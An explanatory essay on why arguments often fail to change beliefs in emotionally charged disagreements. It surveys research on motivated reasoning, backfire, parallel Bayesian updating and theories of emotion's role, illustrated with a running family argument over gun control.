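# Emotion and Reasoning in Charged Disagreements: When Arguments Fail to Change Beliefs

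## What it means for an argument to fail

People who argue about politics, morals or family matters often hear a good argument and keep the view they had before. The usual explanation is that the listener was too angry or too frightened to think straight. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have tested that explanation for decades. Other explanations include prior beliefs, distrust of the source, and the fact that many arguments never reach the people who would need to hear them.

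An aunt and her nephew argue over gun control at a family dinner. She supports stricter gun laws and thinks they reduce homicides, while he opposes them and thinks they don't. He brings out statistics from a state that tightened its laws and saw no fall in homicides, and they both read them. Voices rise, and by the end of the evening neither has changed sides. The nephew concludes that his aunt was too upset to listen. He may be right, but several other explanations also fit the scene, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

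A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as the aunt's view that stricter laws reduce homicides. An attitude is how much a person favours or opposes something, such as her support for those laws. Updating means changing the strength of a belief or attitude after receiving evidence or an argument. The statistics are counter-attitudinal for the aunt, meaning they go against what she already favours, while the nephew welcomes them.

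Affect is the positive or negative feeling that someone attaches to an idea, person or group. It includes feelings too brief or faint to name as an emotion, like the aunt's slight recoil at the words "gun lobby". Anger and fear are emotions, and she could name them if asked. Her anger at the thought of a school shooting is an integral emotion, because the matter she is judging causes it. If she is still angry about the traffic on the way to dinner, that anger is incidental, because it comes from something unrelated.

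### Five outcomes that look alike

"Facts don't change minds" could describe at least five different results of that dinner.

The aunt may never take in the figures, because she leaves the table or gets her news from places where such figures do not appear. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counts missed exposure among the main reasons why false beliefs last. Shortly before the 2016 US election, most Americans who visited untrustworthy news sites did not visit any of the major national fact-checking sites. Of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. Emotion could contribute to this if people avoid reading things they expect to upset them. An experiment that shows the text to every participant cannot detect such avoidance.

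A listener may also read the evidence closely and call it worthless. Biased assimilation means rating evidence as stronger when it supports one's existing view than when it opposes it. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft of a book on political persuasion, warns that the term is misleading, because a person can rate evidence poorly and still move towards it. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border, and compares the progressive's answers, on scales up to 100, with and without the uncle at the table. With the uncle there, liking for him drops from 90 to 8, while support for spending on other kinds of border security rises from 20 to 25. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an angry listener may also be slightly persuaded. Writers who report that people "reject" evidence may mean only that people dislike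 it.

A third possibility is that the figures move her, but by too little for anyone at the table to notice. In a later draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) puts the usual effect of an opinion article or video advertisement at about five percentage points, with a third to a half of that remaining after ten days. In one experiment, some participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax and others read nothing. All then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats; among 518 policy professionals, the gains were 0.52 and 0.29. Republicans moved roughly twice as far as Democrats in both samples, but every group moved in the direction of the argument, although the 0.29 gain has a standard error of 0.20 and could be due to chance. The question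 measured an attitude, but a belief can shift just as slightly. Whether such a small shift is a failure depends on how good the argument was, and Coppock himself says the article lacked strong evidence.

The aunt's belief may also change while her attitude stays the same. She may accept that homicides did not fall but still support the laws because she expects fewer suicides or thinks that nobody needs such weapons. Nyhan's review notes that opinions sometimes stay the same after factual beliefs become more accurate, though findings vary across studies. People may also accept a fact but assign blame for it in a way that suits their politics. It is hard to say when this is an error because support for a law, unlike a factual claim about homicides, depends on a person's values as well as on what the law does.

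Finally, she may leave the table surer than ever that gun laws work. This is backfire, which means updating in the direction opposite to the evidence. Researchers often call it attitude polarization when it concerns attitudes. Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported backfire in two of five experiments published in 2010, but Nyhan now judges it extremely rare. Coppock's Thanksgiving dinner includes a small backfire, in which support for the wall itself drops from 2 to 1. Coppock thinks the listener infers from the wall's supporters that it must be a bad policy. The listener would perhaps have inferred the same if the uncle had offered no argument.

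The nephew cannot tell most of these outcomes apart, because he did not ask his aunt to rate her belief before dinner and cannot compare her with a similar person who missed the conversation.

### How far the evidence should move her

Resistance, as researchers need the word, means updating less than the strength of the evidence warrants, whatever the cause. That definition calls for some standard of what the evidence warrants. The most common one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that relates a person's belief before seeing evidence (the prior) to the belief afterwards (the posterior). It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

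posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Say the aunt is 80% sure that stricter laws reduce homicides and the nephew puts the chance at 20%. Both agree that the statistics would be three times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. The aunt starts at odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/3 gives 4 to 3, a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. The nephew starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 12, a probability of 1/13, or about 8%.

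Both have moved in the direction of the evidence, by exactly the factor it called for, but they still disagree. The aunt still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, so if someone at the table asks her whether gun laws work, she will say yes, as she did before dinner. This is an example of parallel updating, in which people on both sides move in the direction of the evidence by similar amounts and remain apart. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that partisans in the United States respond to political information in roughly this way.

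Whether two people moved by "similar amounts" depends on the scale. The aunt's and nephew's odds each changed by a factor of three, but she moved 23 percentage points and he moved 12. Real data can be just as ambiguous. Coppock notes from Pew Research Center polls that between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, but relative to its starting level, it grew more among Republicans (90%) than among Democrats (70%).

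People who update in parallel can eventually agree, at least on matters of fact. If the aunt and nephew saw five separate sets of statistics, each as strong as the first, and kept agreeing about how strong each set was, she would end below 2% and he at about 0.1%, leaving little to argue about. The same may not hold for attitudes. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an exchange about the book, the political scientist Andrew Little asked how one could apply Bayes' rule to an attitude at all, and nobody had a firm answer. Without a benchmark for attitudes, a researcher can show that people moved little but not that they moved too little.

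People's beliefs can be compared with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. *Bayesian or biased?* does this for the beliefs participants held after receiving political information, and reports that the beliefs of more analytic thinkers were closer to the benchmark.

Even so, following Bayes' rule is a weak test of good sense, because people can choose their own inputs. Coppock gives the example of climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They read a report that the earth is warming, but they think scientists would be 99% likely to publish such a report if climate change is real and 98% likely if it is not. If they apply Bayes' rule correctly, their estimate rises only from 1% to 1.01%.

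### Accuracy and directional motives

The aunt may not have wanted the figures to be right. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave this idea the form that most later research uses. She distinguished an accuracy motive, the wish to reach a true conclusion whatever it turns out to be, from a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a problem. With an accuracy motive, people use the methods they consider most appropriate, and with a directional motive, they use those most likely to produce the answer they want. In the sense relevant to the dinner, motivated reasoning is reasoning whose result a directional motive has changed.

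In this account, people with directional motives still cannot believe whatever they want. They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot find evidence for one, they give up the conclusion they wanted. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall past successes more readily than failures and still feel objective. The aunt may likewise remember every flaw she has heard of in crime statistics. If the figures had come out the other way, she would have remembered other things, but she would not notice this.

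Wanting to be accurate often improves reasoning, but not always. Kunda describes work by Tetlock in which participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they had this expectation before seeing the evidence. In another study, people who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant information sway their predictions more than other participants did, apparently because they thought harder about all the information.

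### Why lasting disagreement does not point to emotion

Kunda opened with a problem that has never been fully resolved. Critics in the 1970s had pointed out that every supposed finding of motivated reasoning could also come from people who had no wish to reach a particular conclusion but found some more plausible given what they already believed.

Suppose the aunt in the gun dispute ends the evening at 73% instead of 57%. One explanation is that she fully accepts the figures, but her wish to be right about gun laws acts like an extra piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the laws work as if they fail. Her odds are then 4 × 1/3 × 2, or 8 to 3, which is 73%. Another is that she has no such wish but distrusts the agency that compiled the figures, so she considers them only 1.5 times as likely if the laws fail as if they work. Her odds are then 4 ÷ 1.5, also 8 to 3. Someone who knows only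 her starting and final beliefs can't tell which explanation is right.

Her low opinion of the statistics does not show whether emotion shaped her reasoning either. Coppock imagines sceptics who think that 5% of climate studies are good, that a good study would find climate change to be real only 1% of the time, and that a bad one would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds climate change real a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds it a hoax a 51% chance. This is extreme biased assimilation, but it follows from badly mistaken starting beliefs and a calculation that involves no wishes or feelings.

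Experiments can run into the same trouble. Researchers often tell some participants that a study reached a welcome conclusion and tell others that it reached an unwelcome one, or they attribute the same information to a friendly party for some and a hostile one for others. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that these changes also alter factors other than motivation that affect how people reason. For example, a conclusion that contradicts what someone already believes is also less credible to them.

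An experiment can be designed to avoid this problem. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects that included crime under President Obama and the effect of gun laws on homicides. For each question, participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was above or below that number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since participants already considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust or distrust the source. Yet they judged messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and the main results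 held in a second sample a year later.

So directional motives do have a moderate effect where prior beliefs cannot account for the result. But a motive is different from an emotion. Kunda used the word for any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and deliberately left open how people mentally represent such wishes. The aunt could want her side to be right as calmly as she wants her train to be on time. The rarity of backfire does not rule out a role for motives. In the exchange among Coppock's critics, Little suggested that motivated reasoning mostly weakens the effect of information and seldom reverses it, and that it may be one reason why the two sides do not converge.

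Studies of emotion's role measure different things. In laboratory tasks, participants often rate how strong they find an argument. Survey experiments compare the beliefs or attitudes of people randomly assigned to read an argument with those of people who did not read it. Brain scans record activity while a person faces a counterargument, but researchers need a separate measure to know whether that person's view changed. Later behaviour, such as a vote or a donation, shows whether a change outlasts the session and affects what people do. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers also have to vary the emotion while keeping the argument the same, for instance by presenting the same figures politely to some listeners and with an insult to others.

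## Theories of how feelings affect the judgement of arguments

Researchers can find out whether emotion matters by varying it while keeping the argument fixed, but they also need a theory of how it affects judgement. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed at least six. These differ on when a feeling enters the process and on what a person gains, if anything, by rejecting good evidence. Some of them require the person to feel hardly any emotion.

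### Feelings that arrive before thoughts

Lodge and Taber, two political scientists at Stony Brook University, think that the aunt begins reacting to the homicide figures before she is aware of thinking about them. *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues* (2005) starts from the idea that people attach a positive or negative feeling to every political leader, group and issue they have evaluated. The feeling is a running tally of past judgements, and it comes to mind automatically whenever the person thinks of that leader, group or issue. This is known as hot cognition.

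The early steps take less than a second, according to Erisen, Lodge and Taber (2014), in *Affective Contagion in Effortful Political Thinking*. The aunt recognises the words "gun laws", and within about 200 milliseconds she has a faint good feeling. Activation then spreads through her memory from one associated idea to the next, favouring ideas that share the good feeling over those that clash with it. The favoured ideas enter her awareness first, and she takes them for reasons. She builds an opinion from them, and that opinion adjusts the stored feeling for next time.

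Affective contagion is the middle step, in which a feeling makes matching considerations easier to retrieve and clashing ones harder. The effect can compound, with each retrieved consideration making similar ones easier to retrieve. Kiil (2023), in *Feel-good Fallacies*, imagines a reader who dislikes non-western immigrants and learns that they have lower employment rates than the majority. "Criminals" now comes to mind more readily than "good neighbours", and after "criminals", "rapists" comes more readily too.

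Lodge and Taber tested the first step with reaction times. Participants saw a political name or issue for 200 milliseconds, a blank screen for 100, and then a word such as "rainbow" or "cancer". They pressed a button to say whether the word was good or bad. Someone who dislikes Republicans should be quicker to call "cancer" bad after seeing "Republican". Conscious expectations take about half a second to form, so a difference this fast must be automatic. Most participants were faster when the two feelings matched and slower when they clashed. The effect was largest for people with strong attitudes and, on harder issues, for people who knew a lot about politics. Lodge and Taber therefore expect well-informed partisans to be the most biased.

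Erisen and colleagues tried to show that fast feelings change how people reason. They asked 224 politics students to type their thoughts about illegal immigration and energy security. Before each thought, a smiling, frowning or neutral cartoon face appeared for 39 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice. On immigration, students shown frowning faces listed an average of 2.53 negative thoughts, compared with 1.40 for those shown smiling faces. They also listed fewer positive thoughts, averaging 0.90 compared with 1.64.

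In a second experiment, 125 students listed thoughts about six immigration policies and saw 42 cartoon faces each. Erisen and colleagues report that the faces affected these thoughts two to three times as much as the students' prior attitudes did. That comparison is misleading because the face scale runs from 0 to 1, while the attitude scale runs from −3 to +3. For restrictive policies, going from frowns to smiles added 3.76 positive thoughts, and moving across the whole attitude scale changed the number by 6 × 0.63, or about 3.8. Few students hold views that extreme, but the figures do not show that the faces had a larger effect than prior attitudes. The first experiment gives better support for a large effect of the faces, although the researchers sorted attitudes into only two or three groups in that experiment.

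Smiling faces raised support for restrictive policies by 1.13 points through the thoughts they brought up, but directly lowered it by 1.10 points, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Erisen and colleagues suspect that a good mood made students less willing to support harsh measures, but they did not measure mood. Experiments in which an incidental cue changes later thoughts or behaviour also have a poor replication record. Of 18 attempts to repeat them with an original author on the team, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction, but none of the 52 attempts by independent teams did. Erisen's students also did not have to judge an argument, so it is still an inference that biased memories lead to biased judgements of evidence.

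If affective contagion shapes how people judge arguments, feelings unrelated to an argument should also affect their judgement of it. An aunt who is annoyed about traffic should be harsher on her nephew's figures, and also on figures that favour her own side. Theories in which she is protecting a belief would not predict the harsher judgement of her own side's figures.

### Rejecting a fact to feel better

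The aunt may instead reject the figures because believing them would hurt. This idea goes back to Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance in the 1950s. Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015), in *Motivated explanation*, describe dissonance as the negative feeling that comes with a perceived conflict, for example between a person's beliefs and new information, or between their values and their actions. This discomfort gives the person a motive to remove the conflict. The aunt has campaigned for gun laws for years, so she feels a pang when the figures suggest that the effort was wasted. The pang goes away if she decides that the figures are unreliable.

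Dissonance research adds that people adjust their beliefs only if they actually feel arousal, attribute it to something they freely chose to do, and have no other easy way to restore their self-esteem. As in Kunda's account, they cannot adjust their beliefs at will, so Patterson and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise.

Political psychologists now often treat this process as a form of emotion regulation, which is anything people do, deliberately or not, to change which emotions they have or how strongly they feel them. Kiil links three biases to three ways of regulating emotion. In this account, voters who rate unwelcome information as weak are reappraising it, or changing what it means in order to change how it feels. Voters who avoid such information are choosing situations that feel better. Kiil attributes disconfirmation bias, the tendency to spend more effort refuting arguments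 against one's views than examining welcome ones, to people directing their attention so as to feel better.

That last link is the least convincing. Kiil's example of directing attention is a nervous speaker who looks at a smiling face in the audience instead of a bored one. An aunt who goes through her nephew's table line by line does the opposite, because she dwells on what upsets her. She might be accepting some discomfort now to get rid of it for good, but then attention alone doesn't explain the relief.

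In the laboratory study *Hot Politics*, 397 participants watched video clips of left-wing or right-wing rhetoric. Clips that clashed with their attitudes evoked negative affect. But the affective responses also led to opinion change, regardless of which emotions participants reported, so feeling bad about a message does not always lead people to defend their old view.

If people reject facts to relieve discomfort, giving them another way to handle it should make them less biased. People who tend to notice and accept unpleasant emotions should judge unwelcome facts more fairly than people who habitually talk themselves out of them, but Danish surveys have not supported this prediction. Lodge and Taber would expect such remedies to do little, because they think the bias comes from how human memory works.

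### Keeping one's place in the group

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, argues that people protect their standing with others. The aunt is one voter among millions, so whether she is right about gun laws makes practically no difference to the number of homicides. But if all her friends support the laws, they may think less of her for doubting them. When the answer to a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty, she senses which answer her friends expect, accepts evidence for it and picks apart evidence against it. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, and she can do it without feeling anything in particular. It may serve her well, even though a country where everyone does it will make poor decisions about guns.

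Researchers disagree about how far identity explains motivated reasoning. A coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy may resist the news because it spoils a pleasure. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note that the news may instead threaten the person's self-concept as a coffee drinker. Even if this explanation is right, it supports a broader idea than Kahan's, because no group will shun someone for giving up coffee. Similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self, though nobody knows whether the same mechanism causes them.

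Kahan would expect the aunt to read the figures differently if her friends changed sides, even if the figures were just as disappointing. His account also implies that people can be persuaded by showing them that a conclusion fits their group's values. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that a conservative may accept climate policies more readily as a way to protect God's creation than as a response to the limits of capitalist growth. Such a success would be ambiguous evidence for Kahan's account, because the religious argument may simply give that listener a better reason. Kahan also expects people who are good with numbers to use their skill to defend their group, an idea known as motivated numeracy.

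### Judging first and finding reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed that people usually reach moral judgements before they reason about them. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgement of good or bad that comes to mind suddenly, without any awareness of having weighed anything. Moral reasoning is slower and takes effort, and people are aware of at least some of its steps. Haidt's social intuitionist model connects intuition and reasoning through six links.

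Suppose the family moves on from homicide rates to whether private citizens should own assault rifles at all. The aunt immediately feels that it is wrong (intuitive judgement). She then looks for arguments for that feeling (post hoc reasoning) and puts them to her nephew (reasoned persuasion). Haidt thinks her arguments will sway him only if they trigger a new intuition, for instance by making him picture a school shooting, and not through their logic. If he is fond of her, her disapproval also influences him without any argument (social persuasion). Two rarer processes involve only one person. In reasoned judgement, logic overrides a weak intuition, and in private reflection, someone finds a competing intuition, often by imagining another person's position.

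The nephew then goes through the same steps in reply. If one of them began without strong feelings, their views will probably move closer together. If both feel strongly, each mostly prompts the other to think of more arguments for the view they already held, and their views may end up further apart.

Haidt offers the model as plausible rather than established, since much of the evidence comes from research on topics other than morality. For example, when people knew a partner's opinion on an issue and expected to discuss it with them, they shifted their own stated opinion towards the partner's before the conversation began. Kahan could cite the same result in support of his own theory.

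Haidt also rightly objects to a study of views on abortion in which opponents tended to believe that life begins at conception. The researchers concluded that the belief caused the opposition, but the opposition could equally have caused the belief. Some of Haidt's own evidence has the same weakness. In interviews about offensive but harmless acts, people's discomfort at the thought of witnessing an act predicted their condemnation better than their claims about harm did, but they may have been uncomfortable because they already condemned the act.

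If Haidt is right, people should keep a moral view even after all their arguments for it have been refuted, a reaction called moral dumbfounding. A new intuition should also be able to change their minds without a new argument.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Perhaps the aunt is doing what people evolved to do in an argument. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason* (2011) that reasoning is mainly for persuading others and judging their attempts to persuade. To guard against error and deceit, listeners assess how competent and well-meaning a speaker is and check whether the message fits what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance. When a message does not fit and the listener does not trust the speaker enough, the simplest response is to reject it. The speaker can then offer an argument, starting from premises the listener accepts and showing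 that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it.

In New Humanist, Mercier and Sperber describe myside bias, speakers' tendency to look for points in their own favour, as a useful feature of reasoning, since people who want to justify themselves should act as their own advocate rather than their own prosecutor. In ProSocial World (2018), they use a puzzle to illustrate that people are also lazy about checking the reasons they produce. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, although anyone who has been to school could work out that it costs five.

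In 2015, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested the distinctive claim that people examine other people's reasons more carefully than their own. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. Of those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. However, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, about half of the participants did notice, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly describe people who were not paying much attention.

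In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber reject what they call the "feel-good" account, in which people believe things because it is pleasant to do so. They argue that evolution is unlikely to have produced such a habit, because false beliefs are harmful. Hunger is unpleasant so that people will look for food, and someone who relieved it by deciding they had already eaten would starve. The argument works well for food but less well for politics, where a voter suffers almost no consequences for being wrong. A taste for comfortable beliefs could survive if people indulged it mainly where mistakes do them little harm. Mercier and Sperber's own theory has a similar gap, since it is not obvious why evolution would favor people who convince others of whatever they already believe.

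In Mercier and Sperber's account, the aunt rejects the figures because they clash with what she believes and she does not trust her nephew's source. She may be annoyed, but her annoyance is not why she rejects them. If this account is right, she should be able to recognise a good argument when someone else makes it, and people who disagree should reason better together than alone. Like-minded groups should be at risk of talking themselves into more extreme views, though Mercier and Sperber (2019) discuss an exception. The twelve Quakers who helped start the British campaign against slavery were like-minded, yet their meetings led them away from immediate emancipation and towards the more realistic aim of ending the slave trade.

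### Anger and anxiety

George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen, who developed the theory of affective intelligence, think that the kind of bad feeling matters, whereas the theories of affective contagion and dissonance only distinguish good feelings from bad ones. They describe two emotional systems. One manages habits and usually lets people handle politics by relying on existing loyalties. The other responds to threats and novelty by making people anxious, which leads them to stop relying on habit and pay attention to new information. An anxious voter should therefore be easier to persuade with good evidence than a calm one.

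Appraisal theories, in which an emotion includes an interpretation of the situation, lead to a similar contrast. Angry people see someone to blame and feel sure of what happened, while frightened people feel uncertain and not in control. If the aunt is angry at the gun lobby, she already feels sure who is at fault and has little reason to study a table of homicides, but if she is afraid for her grandchildren, she has good reason to find out which laws work.

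Anger may have more to do with bargaining than with evidence. *Emotions in Politics* (van Leeuwen and Petersen, 2023) describes emotions as mechanisms that coordinate attention, memory, bodily responses and behaviour to solve a particular kind of problem. Anger responds to someone giving your interests too little weight. If another person counts your welfare at a quarter of their own, they may take a benefit worth 1 to them even if you lose nearly 4. Anger pushes you to raise that weight by threatening harm or withdrawing cooperation. An aunt who shouts at her nephew may want him to take her seriously, which better statistics would not achieve.

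One finding that supports this view is that physically stronger men become angry more easily and are more supportive of war. Researchers also found the link between strength and support for war in Argentina, Denmark and Romania, but did not find it in Israel. The link fits the idea that anger evolved for face-to-face conflict, because a man's strength has no bearing on whether his country should invade another. But it provides little evidence about how angry people judge an argument.

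Unlike the others, these theories predict that anger and anxiety have different effects on how people treat the same evidence, even when both feel equally unpleasant.

### Whether emotion opposes reason

People who blame emotion for a failed argument usually think emotion works against reason. This idea is at least as old as Plato. In a story of his that Haidt retells, the gods made human heads to hold reason and then had to add passionate bodies to carry the heads around.

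David Hume rejected this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), writing that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The aunt can work out by reasoning that a law would save a hundred lives, but this gives her no ground for supporting the law unless she cares about those lives. Hume also thought that people often mistake a calm passion for reason. When the nephew calmly defends his right to own a gun and his aunt raises her voice, both are moved by what they care about, liberty for him and safety for her, even though he may seem to be the only one reasoning.

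Hume held that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the belief. That leaves little room to criticise someone who flies into a rage over a spilled glass of wine, since every belief involved may be true. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa argues that emotions have standards of their own. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so it fits a loose tiger but not a harmless spider, even if the frightened person knows the spider is harmless. De Sousa also argues that emotions help people reason. Logic alone cannot determine which of countless facts to attend to, and emotions make some of them stand out, though these may be the wrong ones.

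In the essay "Feeling Rational" (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an emotion irrational when it comes from false beliefs or from bad ways of forming beliefs. For example, a person is mistaken to stay calm as a hot iron approaches their face because they believe it is cool, or to fear a cool iron because they believe it is hot. Learning the truth can therefore make a person more emotional or less.

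Psychologists have also moved away from the old opposition between emotion and reason. Haidt insists that intuition, reasoning and the appraisals within emotions are all forms of cognition, and van Leeuwen and Petersen call the contrast between emotion and rationality in politics misleading. Kiil points out that even the stored feelings Lodge and Taber describe sum up past experience, so relying on them is a rough and biased approximation of Bayesian updating. If the aunt has read dozens of gun studies and forgotten the details, her distaste for this one may still be informative.

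A fitting emotion does not necessarily help people judge evidence. The aunt's anger about a school shooting fits the facts but may still cause her to misread a table, while a groundless worry might make her read it carefully.

### When an appeal to emotion is a fallacy

An appeal to emotion, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy, is fallacious only when the emotion is irrelevant to whether the conclusion is true and replaces relevant evidence. For example, a student accused of plagiarism may arouse pity by saying they would lose their scholarship if they failed. The pity is irrelevant to whether they copied the essay, though it could matter to how severe the punishment should be.

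The same emotional appeal can therefore be sound or fallacious, depending on the conclusion it is meant to support. Suppose the aunt shows her nephew a photograph of a child who died in a shooting. The photograph does not help her prove that stricter laws reduce homicides. If she is arguing that preventing such deaths is worth some inconvenience to gun owners, his grief is relevant because it helps him grasp how bad such a death is. His grief can still mislead him about scale, since one child's face may move him more than a thousand deaths he cannot picture. He could also answer with an equally moving story about a woman who saved herself with a gun.

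A warning that frightens smokers is a fair argument for quitting if smoking is as dangerous as the warning suggests and quitting reduces the danger. To check such an argument, a listener can set the feeling aside, name the facts that caused it, and ask whether those facts support the conclusion. The same check can keep a listener from dismissing a good argument because the speaker is crying.

### The theories side by side

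More than one of these processes could operate in the same person, so evidence for one theory does not by itself rule out the others.

| Theory | Why the aunt resists the figures | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Affect-first model (Lodge and Taber) | Her stored feelings bring matching thoughts to mind first | Irrelevant bad feelings make people harsher on welcome evidence too |
| Dissonance or emotion regulation | Accepting the figures would hurt | People with another way to handle the discomfort are less biased |
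| Identity-protective cognition (Kahan) | Accepting them could cost her the respect of her friends | The bias changes when the group's position changes |
| Social intuitionist model (Haidt) | Her moral verdict came first, and her reasons only defend it | Refuting the reasons leaves the verdict in place, but a new intuition can change it |
| Argumentative theory (Mercier and Sperber) | The figures clash with her beliefs, and she does not trust the source | People judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else made it |
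| Affective intelligence and appraisal theories | She is angry, and so feels certain already | Anxiety makes people more open to new evidence, and anger does not |

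## Formal models of resistance to evidence

Distrust could explain the aunt's resistance even if emotion played no part, as Mercier and Sperber suggest. Formal models represent each step of belief change as a calculation, so they can show how much resistance distrust produces by itself, what changes when the calculation includes a wish, and why the effects of distrust and wishes are so hard to tell apart.

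### Distrust without emotion

Suppose the aunt is now 90% sure of the claim that stricter gun laws reduce homicides (H). Her nephew, who gives H a 10% chance, reads out a report from an institute that neither of them knows. Both think there is a 50% chance that the institute always reports the truth and a 50% chance that it is a lobby group that reports "not H" whatever the data show. The report's conclusion is "not H".

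If H is false, the institute would have reached this conclusion whether or not it is a lobby group. If H is true, it would have reached this conclusion only if it is a lobby group, which has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, and the aunt's odds on H fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82%.

The report also lowers her trust in the institute. Beforehand, she gave a 45% chance to H being true and the institute being honest, 45% to H being true and the institute being a lobby group, 5% to H being false and the institute being honest, and 5% to H being false and the institute being a lobby group. The report rules out the first possibility. An honest institute now accounts for 5 of the remaining 55 points, so her trust drops from 50% to about 9%. The nephew's trust drops only to about 47%, because the report is roughly what he expected from an honest institute.

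The aunt and her nephew began with the same opinion of the institute, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Yet she barely changes her mind and calls the institute a lobby group, while he still thinks it may well be honest. An observer could mistake this difference for bias.

Their different levels of trust also affect what they learn next. Say both think it 50% likely that gun laws reduce suicides, which is a separate question, and the institute then reports that they do not. A lobby group would have reported this too, regardless of the data. The aunt's estimate falls to 48% and the nephew's to 34%. They now disagree about something they agreed on before, although they have heard the same reports.

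### Adding a wish to the calculation

To represent a wish, Thaler adds a term to Bayes' rule. It is easiest to see with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × m

Here m is the motive, meaning how much more attractive the person finds the claim being true than false, and φ (phi) is the person's susceptibility, meaning how strongly attractiveness affects their reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

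Suppose the aunt trusts the institute and considers its report four times as likely if H is false as if H is true. A Bayesian who started with odds of 9 to 1 on H would end at 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If the aunt starts at the same odds but her wish for the laws to work doubles her final odds, she ends at 18 to 4, or 82%.

Thaler's experiment suggests that a typical motive less than doubles the odds. If the 9-point gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages was centered on 50%, the motive multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for welcome messages and divided them by about 1.2 for unwelcome ones. A motive of that size would leave the aunt at 73%, only four points above the Bayesian answer. Some people have stronger motives, and the effect was larger among stronger partisans.

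A motive term can also produce backfire. If the report were only one and a half times as likely under "not H", a motive that doubled the aunt's odds would outweigh it and raise her confidence in H from 90% to 92%. Since backfire is rare, either motives are usually weaker than the evidence people receive, or they do not add a fixed amount.

*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters with directional motives. In the model, these motives lead voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and they reduce the influence of a politician's performance on what voters believe.

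Anger could increase the motive or the susceptibility, but so could a bet on the outcome.

### The identification problem

The aunt's confidence fell from 90% to 82% in both examples, so those two figures cannot show whether distrust or a wish kept it from falling further. This is an identification problem, meaning the data fit two explanations equally well.

More data of the same kind would not help distinguish motive from distrust. Suppose five unrelated institutes all report "not H". If the aunt wants H to be true and her motive doubles her odds on H each time, each report has the net effect of halving those odds, and they fall from 9:1 to 9:32, a probability of 22%. If she has no such motive but suspects each institute of being a lobby group, each report also halves her odds, with the same result.

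Andrew Little formalized the problem in a 2025 article. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) takes that article as its starting point. People who are sure of something because they want it to be true respond to new information much like people who are sure of it because of what they have learned. If a wish has affected only a person's prior, almost no experiment can detect it, because the person then updates just as a Bayesian with that prior would. Such a wish is also less harmful in the long run. If the aunt's wish doubled her odds only once, at the start, five reports that she considered four times as likely if H were false than if it were true would bring her belief in H below 2%.

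Tappin and colleagues find the same problem in experiments that vary a study's conclusion (outcome switching) or the party that endorses the information (party cues). Random assignment can isolate the effect of motivation only if the varied feature affects reasoning through motivation alone, a condition called excludability. The institute example violates this condition because the report's conclusion also changes what the aunt believes about its source. If the report had supported H, she would have been certain that the institute was honest, since a lobby group would never have published that result. Because it opposed H, she is 91% sure that the institute is a lobby group. An outcome-switching experiment would record this difference as a very large bias, even though she has no wish for either conclusion.

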